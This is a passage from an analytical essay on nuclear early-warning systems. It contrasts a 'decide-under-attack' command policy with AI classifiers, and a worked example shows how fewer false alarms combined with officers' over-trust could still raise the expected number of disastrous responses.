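Their remedy nevertheless fits Podvig's view, since it changes the command system and leaves the classifier as it is. At present an American president can order retaliation on a warning alone, before any warhead has landed. Under the policy they favour, "decide-under-attack", the president could give a delayed order and cancel it if the warning proved false. They concede that an enemy might defeat this by faking a signal on several systems and then cutting communications. Still, the policy would provide time regardless of the software's quality, while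 AI may not provide any. Tamburrini points out that people have to verify a classifier's output, and a two-minute check would offset two minutes saved on analysis.

Both concerns affect the expected number of disastrous responses a year, which is the number of false alarms multiplied by the chance that people act disastrously on each one. Podvig is mainly concerned with the second factor, and a new classifier can change both. Suppose it cuts serious false alarms from four a year to two, but officers come to trust it so much that the chance of a disastrous response to each alarm rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Engineers who measure the system by its false alarms would rate it twice as good, even though the expected number of disastrous responses would have risen fivefold, from 0.0004 to 0.002 a year.
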